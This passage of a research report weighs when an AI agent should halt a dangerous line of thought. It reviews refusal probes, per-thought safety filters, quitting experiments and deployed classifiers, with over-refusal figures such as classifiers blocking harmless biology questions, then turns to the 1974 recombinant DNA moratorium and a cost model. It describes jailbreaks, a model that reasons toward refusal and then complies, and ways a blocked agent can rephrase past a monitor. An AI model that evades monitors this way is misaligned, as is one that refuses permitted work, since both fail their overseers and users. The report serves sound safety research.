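Different evidence can help a checker catch errors even when it is the same model as the thinker. *VeriHarness* (2026) gives several reasons why a model can catch its own mistakes. The checker can concentrate on one claim, look up a source the thinker didn't consult, or redo a calculation. It can also compare several attempts at the same problem and investigate where they differ.

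Jin and colleagues tried a check of this kind on medical images. When a model's proposed answer differed from its fresh attempt, they reduced the disagreement to one narrow visual question. The model answered that question without seeing either answer, and a fixed rule then decided whether the observation supported the original answer. This overturned 24% of the wrong answers the model had accepted, but also 12% of the right ones. The check still depended on the model detecting a disagreement.

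An agent worried about a cipher could likewise replace "Is this line of thought dangerous?" with "Which banks still use this cipher?" and look up the answer. A lookup can correct a false belief that every copy of the model shares. But the agent has to know which fact matters, and it will not ask about a hazard it has never considered.

The checker may also do better if it doesn't see the thinker's estimate. Beaumaster and Schrater analysed a forecasting tournament in which some people received the same training and some worked in teams that could see one another's forecasts. People with the same training were no more likely to be wrong together than people with different training, but teammates were wrong together about 15% more often than people from different teams. People may not have been assigned to teams at random, so seeing the forecasts might not be the cause, but withholding the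 thinker's estimate from the checker is an easy precaution.

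## Language models that stop partway: early warnings and the option to quit

A checker that reads a finished line of thought can stop an agent from acting on it, but preventing the thought itself requires an earlier warning. Researchers have looked for such warnings in language models that reason at length before they answer, and have also tested what models do when they are allowed to quit. Nearly all of this work is about harmful answers and actions, rather than thoughts that are dangerous in themselves.

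### Predicting an unsafe answer before the reasoning ends

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave harmful requests to open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Extra training on mathematics and science had weakened these models' earlier safety training, so they often complied. The researchers tried to predict from a model's reasoning whether it would go on to refuse.

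The best predictor was a linear probe. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model (its activations) at the end of a sentence of reasoning and turns the sum into a probability. Chan and colleagues compared it with language models and trained classifiers that read the reasoning as text. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of predicted refusals that were correct with the share of actual refusals that the method found. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the scores out of 100 were:

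| Set of harmful requests | Guessing | Best reader of text | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 27 | 52 | 69 |
| SORRY-Bench | 24 | 52 | 71 |
| HarmBench | 33 | 65 | 74 |

In a smaller test of 60 examples, the probe also did better than GPT-4.1 and seven graduate students. Students who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who had seen none, apparently because they learned to rely on irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning.

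A model's written reasoning is a poor warning of a harmful answer because the two often don't match. One model wrote that a request was illegal and that it should not respond, then gave the instructions anyway. An agent that judged its own danger by rereading its notes could be misled in the same way.

The probe's F1 rose steadily, from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. Chan and colleagues conclude that a reliable prediction requires about half of the reasoning. That is early enough to prevent a harmful answer, but it may be too late if the reasoning itself is dangerous. For example, an agent looking for flaws in a cipher might find one in the first half.

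The study used only harmful requests, so it doesn't measure how often the probe would raise false alarms during ordinary work. Even on harmful requests, the probe made many errors. Its F1 score was 69 on StrongReject, where about 27% of the answers were refusals. That score could mean that the probe missed about 11% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 31% of the refusals.

### Scoring every thought

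Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SFCoT*, built a system that checks each thought and can halt the reasoning. It gives every thought a safety score between 0 and 1, where 1 is safe:

safety score = 0.3 × wording + 0.5 × meaning + 0.2 × context

The wording score comes from a list of sensitive terms, and the meaning score comes from a small neural network. The context score depends on how the thought fits with the rest of the reasoning, and is meant to catch attempts to evade the rules over several steps. If the total is below a threshold, the system halts. If it falls in a grey zone, the system paraphrases the thought several times and scores each version. If those scores vary widely, it replaces the thought with a safer one.

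Averaging the three scores can hide a danger that shows up in only one of them. A thought that gets 1 for wording, 1 for meaning and 0 for context still scores 0.8. The last step from a flaw in a cipher to a working attack might score this way, because it could be a few ordinary lines of algebra. Using the lowest score instead would avoid the problem but cause more false halts.

The test used Qwen3-8B and 195 prompts designed to defeat its safety training. Without protection, 115 succeeded. A common filter that looked only at the final answer reduced this to 88, and SFCoT reduced it to 24. Checking the reasoning clearly helped, though a better final-answer filter might have narrowed the gap.

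SFCoT also made the model worse at ordinary tasks. The model's average score on three tests of general ability fell from 78.84% to 71.93%, and its score on grade-school arithmetic fell from 89.84% to 82.67%. Pan, Yu and colleagues suggest that some of the test questions contained potential risks, but that is unlikely for grade-school arithmetic. More likely, the system halted or rewrote harmless reasoning. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, SFCoT would be worth using only if a successful attack did at least about 1,500 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

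Rewriting a doubtful thought led to much better answers than cutting the reasoning off. A language model rated their quality at 4.6 and 2.1, respectively, on a scale from 1 to 5. But rewriting helps only if the agent can carry on without the original thought, and it does nothing about a thought that was harmful to have.

### Whether thinking changes the decision

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that a model usually decides whether to do something harmful before it starts reasoning, whereas these methods assume it decides while reasoning. They tested four open models with up to about 20 billion parameters on 2,500 harmful requests and 2,885 harmless ones.

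A linear probe could predict refusal from the model's activations at the first token of reasoning. Given one request the model would refuse and one it would answer, the probe ranked them correctly 84–95% of the time. The token itself, usually a stock opening word, gave almost no information.

Ri and colleagues then cut the reasoning off after its first fifth and had each model answer several times from that point. The answers to a given request were nearly always all refusals or all compliant, so the rest of the reasoning rarely affected the outcome. In 15–34% of cases, the reasoning switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance, but 71–92% of these switches made no significant difference to the outcome.

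Turning reasoning off altogether left between 70% and 97% of decisions unchanged, depending on the model and the type of request. Where decisions did change, the models mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other. Three of the four models complied more often with both harmful and harmless requests when they reasoned, and the fourth refused both more often. In this report's terms, reasoning moved the threshold but didn't improve the hazard estimate.

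Attempts to make models reconsider have had similar results. Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, insert a reminder about safety when a model seems to be settling on a course. With one model, this raised the share of safe answers on HarmBench from 45% to 90.5%. Ri and colleagues retested the method on other models and harder requests:

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
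|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% → 80.8% | 6.0% → 11.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% → 32.5% | 21.2% → 44.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% → 33.3% | 38.5% → 70.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% → 21.3% | 44.9% → 49.2% |

With reminders, Phi-4-Reasoning refused 14 more of every 100 harmful requests and 32 more of every 100 harmless ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage the harmful requests could do. A designer could get some of the same effect by telling the model to refuse more often.

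The two probe studies conflict less than they appear to. Chan and colleagues' probe already performed well above chance before any reasoning, and they also suspected that models decide the outcome early. An early decision partly helps an agent that has to avoid dangerous thoughts, because a monitor could read the decision before the thought takes place.

However, the probe predicts what the model will do, and someone still has to judge whether that is dangerous. Predicting compliance is the same as predicting harm when every request is harmful, but in ordinary use nearly all compliance is harmless. A model that fails to recognise a danger will comply as confidently as it would with a harmless request.

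Ri and colleagues studied only refusal, and only in fairly small models; larger models may make better use of their reasoning. But when a switch had a significant effect in their study, it moved the answer in the direction of the text 87–98% of the time, so real deliberation does occur, though rarely.

### Giving an agent the option to quit

An agent may also be able to recognise danger for itself and stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 tasks involving tools for managing things such as bank accounts, medical records and smart locks. A language model simulated the tools. The users' requests were innocent but left out something important, and the simulator steered events towards trouble.

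Each model attempted the tasks under three prompts. The baseline prompt did not mention quitting. The second allowed the model to quit whenever it wanted to. The third required it to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or lacked the information to act safely, unless a definitely safe action was available or it could safely find out more. Taken literally, this requirement sets the acceptable probability of harm at zero, as the nonperson predicate does.

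One task was to move a user's entire Bitcoin balance to an address saved in a note, but the note contained two addresses. Under the baseline prompt, the agent used the first. When it only had permission to quit, it noticed the ambiguity but sent the money anyway. Under the explicit instructions, it stopped and asked which address to use.

Another language model, Qwen3-32B, scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Permission to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. Explicit instructions raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The results for five of the models under explicit instructions, compared with the baseline, were:

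| Model | Tasks quit | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.008 → 2.223 | 1.049 → 1.034 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.894 → 1.866 | 1.164 → 0.852 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 0.847 → 1.135 | 1.056 → 1.119 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.783 → 2.113 | 1.963 → 1.907 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.450 → 0.410 | 0.779 → 0.813 |

The average loss of helpfulness is small partly because many of the models hardly ever quit. Five of the twelve quit more than a quarter of their tasks. Those five gained 0.73 in safety on average and lost 0.15 in helpfulness, which is still a good tradeoff in tasks like these.

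GPT-5 was nearly as safe as Claude 4 Sonnet and far more helpful, although it quit only a sixth as often. It quit just 17 tasks. Those tasks could explain its whole gain in safety only if each score had risen from almost the worst possible to almost the best, so the instructions probably also made it more careful in the tasks it finished. How often an agent quits is therefore a poor measure of how well it judges danger.

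The scoring also favours quitting. An agent gets 3 for safety whenever it has taken no risky action, so one that quit every task at once would have a perfect safety score. It would presumably not be very helpful, but most of the models scored only about 1 for helpfulness to begin with, so quitting could not lower their scores much.

The experiment provides little evidence about rare catastrophes, for three reasons. First, any action likely to do severe harm scores 0, whether it loses a user $2,000 or shuts down a city's traffic lights. Second, averaging can hide a disaster. An agent that scored 3 on 999 tasks and killed someone on the thousandth would average 2.997, higher than the 2 averaged by an agent that risked a small, reversible mistake on every task. Third, a sample of 144 tasks is too small to reveal rare disasters.

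Every task had a hazard built into it, so quitting was nearly always defensible. Bonagiri and colleagues did not measure how often the same instructions would make an agent abandon ordinary work, though an agent that took them literally would abandon much of it. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may respond differently.

### False stops in deployed systems

Companies that use safety checks in live products can measure how often those checks stop harmless work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives unusually full figures for a programming agent. Without auto mode, Claude Code asks the user to approve each risky action, and users accept 93% of these requests. In auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks these actions instead.

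The classifier has two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is deliberately strict. The second reasons about whatever the first flagged and clears most of it. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted:

| Check | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
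| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

With only 52 dangerous cases, the true miss rate for both stages could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The false-stop rate is much more certain because harmless actions are easy to collect. Almost any check for rare dangers will have this imbalance, which could tempt a designer to improve the false-stop rate because it is easier to measure.

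The second stage removes about 95% of the false stops but lets through another tenth of all dangerous actions. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, the strict first stage alone would be better only if a missed danger did more than about 7,800 times as much harm as a false stop. Deleting a company's main database might well do that much harm, but overwriting a draft would not.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated a request to clean up some code as permission to overwrite the project's history. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. Leaving them out also avoids some of the bias that models show when they rate their own work in the same conversation.

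A false stop does little harm in auto mode because it doesn't end the task. The agent learns why the classifier blocked the action and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the system hands over to a person. If every false stop ended the task, even a false-stop rate of 0.4% per action would give a task with 200 checked actions about a 55% chance of ending needlessly.

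Allowing retries is riskier when the danger is a thought. An agent that knows which thought the classifier blocked may reach the same conclusion by another route, like the model that wrote "ten" to get past a filter for 10. If the classifier independently missed each rephrasing of a dangerous idea 17% of the time, the idea would have a 43% chance of getting through before three blocks in a row.

Human reviewers did worse than auto mode in a later test. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each received one plainly dangerous request among the ordinary ones. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful in a test environment than they would be with their own files.

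The testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, so a tired human reviewer adds very little to this classifier.

We can't tell from the number of blocks how many were necessary. At one company, auto mode blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions, and Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode is useful. But if every session were harmless and had about 26 checked actions, a false-stop rate of 0.4% per action would produce the same figure.

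For ordinary conversations, false stops can be much rarer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that refused 0.05% of real traffic. Anthropic explains that a probe on the model's activations screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier. According to a United Nations University summary, the probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges. Out of 10,000 exchanges, the probe would flag about 550 and the system would refuse five. Even a probe too inaccurate to make the final decision can reduce the number of exchanges the better classifier has to examine.

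A company can also choose to accept many more false stops. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately made the classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry overcautious, and they intervened in just under 5% of sessions. That rate is hard to compare with the other system's, because refusing 0.05% of exchanges would also affect nearly 5% of sessions if each had 100 exchanges.

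Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in which the classifiers block some requests the company believes are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for more than two weeks. A new classifier then blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless programming. By Anthropic's account, weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the added protection was probably small.

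The margin was widest in biology, where Fable 5 at first declined almost every question. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) justifies this by citing the possibility of catastrophic misuse, such as help with a biological weapon. In August 2026, a retrained classifier cut biology interventions by about 85%. In testing, it still generally caught harmful requests and those that could serve good or bad ends. If it does so in practice, roughly 85% of the earlier interventions were unnecessary even by Anthropic's cautious standard.

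Later models have kept some of the margin. Anthropic wrote in the system card for Fable 5.1 that the model's safeguards caused fewer false stops than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to intervene than those of Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. A wider margin makes sense for a more capable model because the same mistake could do more harm.

When a classifier intervenes, Fable 5 passes the request to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, instead of refusing outright. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on a difficult set of tasks for agents, the pass rate was 22.8% when Fable 5 did the work and 17.6% when Opus 4.8 took over. This gap is only a rough measure of what the switch loses, because the tasks that triggered the classifiers may have been harder or easier than the rest.

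An agent could treat a suspicious line of thought in the same way and hand it to a version of itself that isn't capable of reaching the dangerous conclusion. This would lose less than halting if the weaker version could still do something useful, but it may not be able to for the most valuable work. In August 2026, Fable 5 still handed questions about virology, toxicology and the design of new molecules to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use it for their research. A false-stop rate doesn't reflect the value of that lost research, because it gives each of their questions the same weight as a question from a student's homework.

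## The recombinant DNA moratorium: what halting costs

In 1974, biologists had to decide whether to halt some of their own research because of a danger nobody had measured. They had recently learned to make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. The technique could lead to new drugs and a better understanding of genes, but some of its developers feared it could also create new diseases.

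In an open letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to stop two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. Researchers usually grew recombinant DNA in the bacterium *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria. The eleven signatories feared that the new DNA might spread from the laboratory and cause cancer or other diseases.

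Paul Berg had already given up a tumour-virus experiment of this kind two years earlier. According to Time's *Doomsday*, he was shocked when other scientists asked him for the materials to do the same experiment. His stopping would have prevented little if they had gone ahead.

The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments would be postponed or abandoned. They proposed to continue the halt until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to contain them, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that many scientists protested but everyone observed the moratorium.

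### Resuming under safeguards

The meeting took place seven months later at the Asilomar conference centre in California. About 150 people attended, 16 of them journalists, according to Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*. They had few data to go on, but they agreed that most of the work should resume. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, matched the safeguards to the estimated risk:

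| Risk | Example | Some of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Most DNA from cold-blooded animals | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | DNA from animal viruses or from mammals | Gloves, lower air pressure, weakened bacteria |
| High | Organisms that could cause severe disease | Airlocks, showers, bacteria proven unable to spread |

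The conference still ruled out some experiments, including those with genes for toxins or DNA from highly dangerous organisms. Its categories were provisional, and scientists would start with the strictest protection and adjust it as they learned more. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them because, according to the National Library of Medicine, a few years of experience had shown the danger to be minimal.

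Neither the signatories nor the conference estimated what was lost because of the halt. When scientists only postponed an experiment, the loss was the benefit that would have arrived during the delay. If the halt had delayed a drug by the full seven months, and that drug helps 12,000 people a year, 7,000 people would have gone without it. The halt probably delayed drugs by less than that. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalls that useful products took longer than scientists had predicted because manipulating genes for practical purposes turned out to be hard.

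The moratorium had other drawbacks, such as years of public argument and the threat of restrictive laws. In a 1977 interview quoted in the Science History Institute's magazine Distillations, Berg said that speaking out had been right at the time, but he was unsure about doing it again.

### What the absence of disaster shows

Berg writes that scientists have since done hundreds of millions of experiments with recombinant DNA without incident, and that nearly everyone now agrees with those who thought it posed no danger. If 300 million independent experiments have caused no harm, the average chance of harm per experiment is probably below one in 100 million.

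This is strong evidence about ordinary experiments, but much weaker evidence about the few that people most feared. If 10,000 of the 300 million were of that kind, a clean record among them would show only that each one's chance of causing harm was probably below about one in 3,000. Scientists also did the riskier work under tighter containment, so the safeguards may partly explain the clean record.

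We can learn even less from the fact that no epidemic began during the moratorium. Suppose that continuing the experiments would have had a 1% chance of starting one in that time. There would have been a 99% chance of no epidemic even without the halt, so we can't infer from its absence whether the halt prevented one.

Whether the halt was a good decision depends on what its supporters could have known in 1974, so it could have been justified even if the danger turned out not to exist. But the later record shows that the early estimates of danger were too high for most of the work. Scientists learned this only by resuming their experiments, which a permanent ban would have prevented. Containment limited the harm that any one experiment was likely to do, somewhat as the trusted region limits each loss for Liaw and Plaut's abstaining learner.

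### A profession is not an agent

The biologists halted experiments, but they spent the moratorium discussing the hazards and designing bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. An agent that halts a line of thought, by contrast, may lose the reasoning it needs to judge whether the halt was right.

In the 1970s, some scientists were sure that recombinant DNA research would lead to disaster, and others were sure that it was harmless. Copies of one agent would probably disagree less than members of a profession do. But an agent can halt without persuading anyone, while the moratorium depended on the cooperation of every laboratory that could do the work.

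Berg believes that the public trusted the scientists because they had warned about their own work and stood to lose from a halt. A warning from an agent trained to give warnings is less persuasive. Berg also doubts that the same approach would settle disputes in which people have financial interests or irreconcilable moral views, such as those over embryonic stem cells. The moratorium shows that a voluntary halt can work, but a single case with favourable conditions is little evidence of how often one would.

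### Whether caution only moves the risk

Halting can also leave people exposed to dangers that the abandoned work would have reduced. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses this objection to argue against the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against a possible harm before it is proven. In its strong form, the principle requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein argues that this gives no guidance, because every option carries some possible risk and so the principle forbids them all, including not regulating. For example, a ban on nuclear power may increase the use of coal, and lengthy drug tests protect patients from bad drugs but also delay good ones.

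Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems workable only because people overlook some of the risks. For example, they feel losses more keenly than forgone gains and pay most attention to dangers that come easily to mind. An agent could make the same mistake if its records listed the harms its thoughts had caused but not the harms its halted thoughts would have prevented.

Sunstein does not object to weaker versions of the precautionary principle, which say only that regulators need not wait for certainty before acting. For instance, it is worth spending a lot of money to remove a one in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths. This is the same reasoning as weighing a hazard against a benefit.

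Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong version too. On this reading, the principle makes companies responsible for showing that their products are safe, which gives them a reason to investigate before anyone is hurt. It does not ignore trade-offs or demand the end of all risk. That works for a chemical company, which can test a small amount of a product under controlled conditions. An agent would find it harder to show that a thought is harmless, because the only conclusive test may be to have the thought.

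Graham and Wiener (1995), in *Risk vs. Risk*, provide a vocabulary for these side effects. They call the danger that a policy is meant to reduce the target risk, and any danger that the policy creates or increases a countervailing risk. Their four types, as Esty, in *What's the Risk in Risk?*, describes them, can be applied to an agent that stops studying a flawed cipher:

| Type | New danger | Example |
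|---|---|---|
| Offset | Same kind, same people | The cipher's users stay exposed because nobody repairs the flaw |
| Substitution | Different kind, same people | The users switch in haste to a system that loses their data |
| Transfer | Same kind, different people | The agent's owner drops the cipher, and thieves attack others who still use it |
| Transformation | Different kind, different people | A hospital waiting for a repaired cipher delays sharing records, and patients get worse care |

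A countervailing risk isn't necessarily as large as the target risk. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, cites US government figures for airbags. Driver's-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, about 1% of the number saved. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children, about 20% of the number saved. Both kinds reduced total deaths, but the passenger airbags did so partly at the expense of children.

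A better design can sometimes reduce both risks. Disconnecting an airbag protects children but leaves adults unprotected, whereas an airbag that adjusts to the passenger could protect both. Graham and Wiener call such improvements "risk-superior".

Side effects can also be good, and Rascoff and Revesz object in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* that people who study countervailing risks usually leave out the good ones. Stricter limits on carbon monoxide from cars were meant to clean the air, but they also reduced deaths from suicide and accidental poisoning. The moratorium had a side benefit too, if Berg is right that it won the public's trust, and it may also have hastened the development of safer bacteria.

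Whipple, in *Redistributing Risk*, says that nobody knows how often safety measures shift risk elsewhere, but that many, perhaps most, work without conspicuous shifts. Wiener is almost sure that three decades of regulation did more good than harm, but acknowledges that this is hard to test because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The argument that caution shifts risk is a good reason to count the losses from halting, but it doesn't show that they exceed the gains.

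### When halting lowers total risk

Suppose an agent's filter flags 1,000 lines of thought. One would cause 10,000 units of harm, 20 would produce warnings that each prevent 300 units, and the other 979 would make no difference. Halting all 1,000 avoids 10,000 units of harm but gives up warnings that would have prevented 6,000, for a net reduction of 4,000.

If the agent has overestimated the harm tenfold, the dangerous line would do only 1,000 in harm, and halting everything loses 5,000. Halting is a mistake whenever the true harm is below 6,000, so an overestimate of 70% is enough to turn the gain into a loss.

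An underestimate would matter more. If the harm is actually 100,000, halting gains 94,000. If an agent thinks its estimate of 10,000 is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low, the mean harm is 50,500 and halting gains 44,500 on average, so the agent should halt.

More generally, let *p* be the share of flagged lines that are dangerous and *L* the harm from each. Let *q* be the share that would produce a warning and *W* the harm that each warning would prevent. Finally, let *S* be the average harm, per halted line, from whatever the agent does instead of thinking. Halting all the flagged lines lowers total risk if:

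*pL* > *qW* + *S*

In the example, *pL* is 10, *qW* is 6 and *S* is 0, so halting reduces expected harm by 4 per line. A policy of halting is safe only if the inequality holds.

Like the abstaining learner, the agent needs a safe default, so that *S* is small. In 1974 the default was to continue older kinds of biology, which added no obvious danger. In the example, halting would increase total risk if the agent's default did harm of more than 4 per line.

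The benefit the agent gives up by halting must also be limited. If one of the 20 warnings would have prevented harm of 20,000 instead of 300, halting everything would lose 15,700. Warnings about pandemics or wars could prevent far more harm.

Small benefits also matter, though a comparison of risks leaves them out. If each of the 979 unimportant lines was worth a little over 4 to somebody, their combined value would exceed the 4,000 gained by halting. A low false-stop rate reduces this loss.

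Finally, the signs the filter relies on must not mainly mark thoughts about preventing danger. Someone designing a vaccine has to think about how a disease spreads, and someone repairing a cipher has to think about how to break it. Suppose warnings make up one in 1,000 of the agent's lines of thought. A filter that ignored the subject of a thought would halt about one warning for every 1,000 lines it flagged, and halting would gain 9,700. The filter in the example halts 20 warnings because danger and its prevention share a vocabulary. If it halted 34, halting everything would do more harm than good.

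The 1974 letter that called for the moratorium also asked for a programme of experiments to evaluate the hazards. If the moratorium had covered that research too, scientists could not have gathered the evidence needed to end it.

### Pausing and limiting the scope

An agent can often do better than halting a line of thought for good or pursuing it freely, for example by pausing to gather evidence. Suppose the agent in the example thinks the harm is equally likely to be 10,000 or 1,000. Compared with halting everything, continuing loses 4,000 in the first case and gains 5,000 in the second, for an average gain of 500. If a pause would reveal which case is true, the agent could halt in the first and continue in the second, for an average gain of 2,500, not counting any loss from the delay.

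If the delay makes the warnings 10% less valuable, the average gain falls to 2,200. Pausing is still better than continuing at once as long as the warnings lose less than two-thirds of their value. A delay of even a few hours could make a tornado warning worthless.

A pause is useful only if the agent can learn something during it. In 1974 the biologists planned a meeting and agreed in advance on what would justify resuming their experiments. If an agent pauses a thought without arranging for anyone to gather evidence, it has in effect abandoned the thought.

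Another option is to limit the scope of the thought. An agent might study a cipher's weaknesses without working out a usable attack, or reason in an isolated system that deletes its notes. Suppose that such limits remove 99% of the harm in the example and 10% of the value of the warnings. Compared with halting everything, the results are:

| Policy | If the harm is 10,000 | If the harm is 1,000 |
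|---|---|---|
| Continue freely | −4,000 | +5,000 |
| Halt everything | 0 | 0 |
| Continue within limits | +5,300 | +5,390 |

Continuing within limits is best in both cases, so the agent doesn't have to know which estimate of the harm is right. This may be the most useful lesson of Asilomar. When the harm is 10,000, continuing within limits is still better than halting unless the limits let through more than 54% of the harm.

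Nobody knows how well such limits would work for thoughts. Participants at the conference expected weakened bacteria to make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude, and Berg and colleagues insisted that scientists test the bacteria rigorously before relying on them. No comparable results exist for reasoning. An agent that stops just short of working out an attack may already know enough for someone else to finish it, and isolation would not protect a simulated person who suffers inside the system.

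### Asking for help

An agent that can't judge a danger could ask someone who can. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study when this is enough to keep a learner safe. In each round of their model, the agent sees a situation and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run, and its regret is how far that chance falls below the mentor's.

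The agent never observes these probabilities and doesn't have to suffer a catastrophe to learn, so the approach suits dangers that are too rare or too severe for trial and error. In place of feedback, Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that an action the mentor would take in one situation is nearly as safe in a very similar one.

Their Theorem 4.1 shows that this assumption is not enough. If the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question shrinks toward zero, then in the worst case its regret approaches 1 as the run gets longer, which means the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

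The proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and learning which one reveals nothing about the other sections. Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, and the agent guesses wrongly in about half of them. If the differences between actions are as steep as the proof allows, a wrong guess has on average a one in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about one in 77,000. It could solve this problem by asking 10,000 questions, one per section, but the worst case for a longer run has more sections.

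Theorem 5.2 gives conditions under which asking does work. The agent must know a set of possible policies that includes the mentor's, and this set must be simple enough to learn from examples in the ordinary setting without catastrophes. For some sets, the situations must also not be too concentrated in a few places. The agent then keeps a weight for each candidate policy, and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It usually follows a policy chosen according to these weights, but asks for help in two cases:

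- at random, with a small probability, to check its candidate policies
- whenever the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action it is about to take

The random checks make wrong actions rare, and the questions about unfamiliar situations keep each wrong action from being very dangerous. If situations have *n* dimensions and there are *T* rounds, the expected regret and number of questions are at most constant multiples of:

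regret: *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)) × ln *T*

questions: *T*^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)) × ln *T*

The regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks a question therefore approach zero as the run gets longer. The abstaining learner had no such guarantee when every input was unfamiliar, because it had nobody to ask.

The run may have to be extremely long before the theorem's limits are informative. With the constants set to 1 and only one dimension, the limit on regret becomes informative after about 100 rounds, but the limit on questions is higher than the number of rounds until there are about 24 million. In ten dimensions, the limit on regret stays above 1, and is therefore uninformative, for more than 10⁴¹ rounds. The method might do much better in practice than the theorem guarantees, but the paper doesn't test it.

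The theorem also guarantees only that the agent will be nearly as safe as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the agent at all. Nobody at Asilomar could have been such a mentor, since the experts disagreed and had little data. A copy of the agent would also be a poor mentor, because it would probably share the agent's mistakes.

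Questions also take up the mentor's time. Suppose the agent in the example asks about all 1,000 flagged lines, and the mentor stops the dangerous one 90% of the time but also wrongly stops a fifth of the warnings. Before counting the mentor's time, asking gains 3,800 compared with halting everything, so it is worthwhile if the time spent on each question is worth less than 3.8. But if the mentor were as inattentive as the paid testers who refused only 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands, the expected harm would be about 8,600, which is more than all the warnings are worth, so halting everything would be better.

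Asking for help must also be safe. The agent has to recognise that it needs help before it has the dangerous thought, and describe the thought without passing the danger on. The biologists published a list of the experiments that worried them most. They were mainly afraid of accidents, and their colleagues were already planning such experiments, so the list probably gave away little. Publishing it would have been a worse idea if they had been trying to stop someone from making a weapon.
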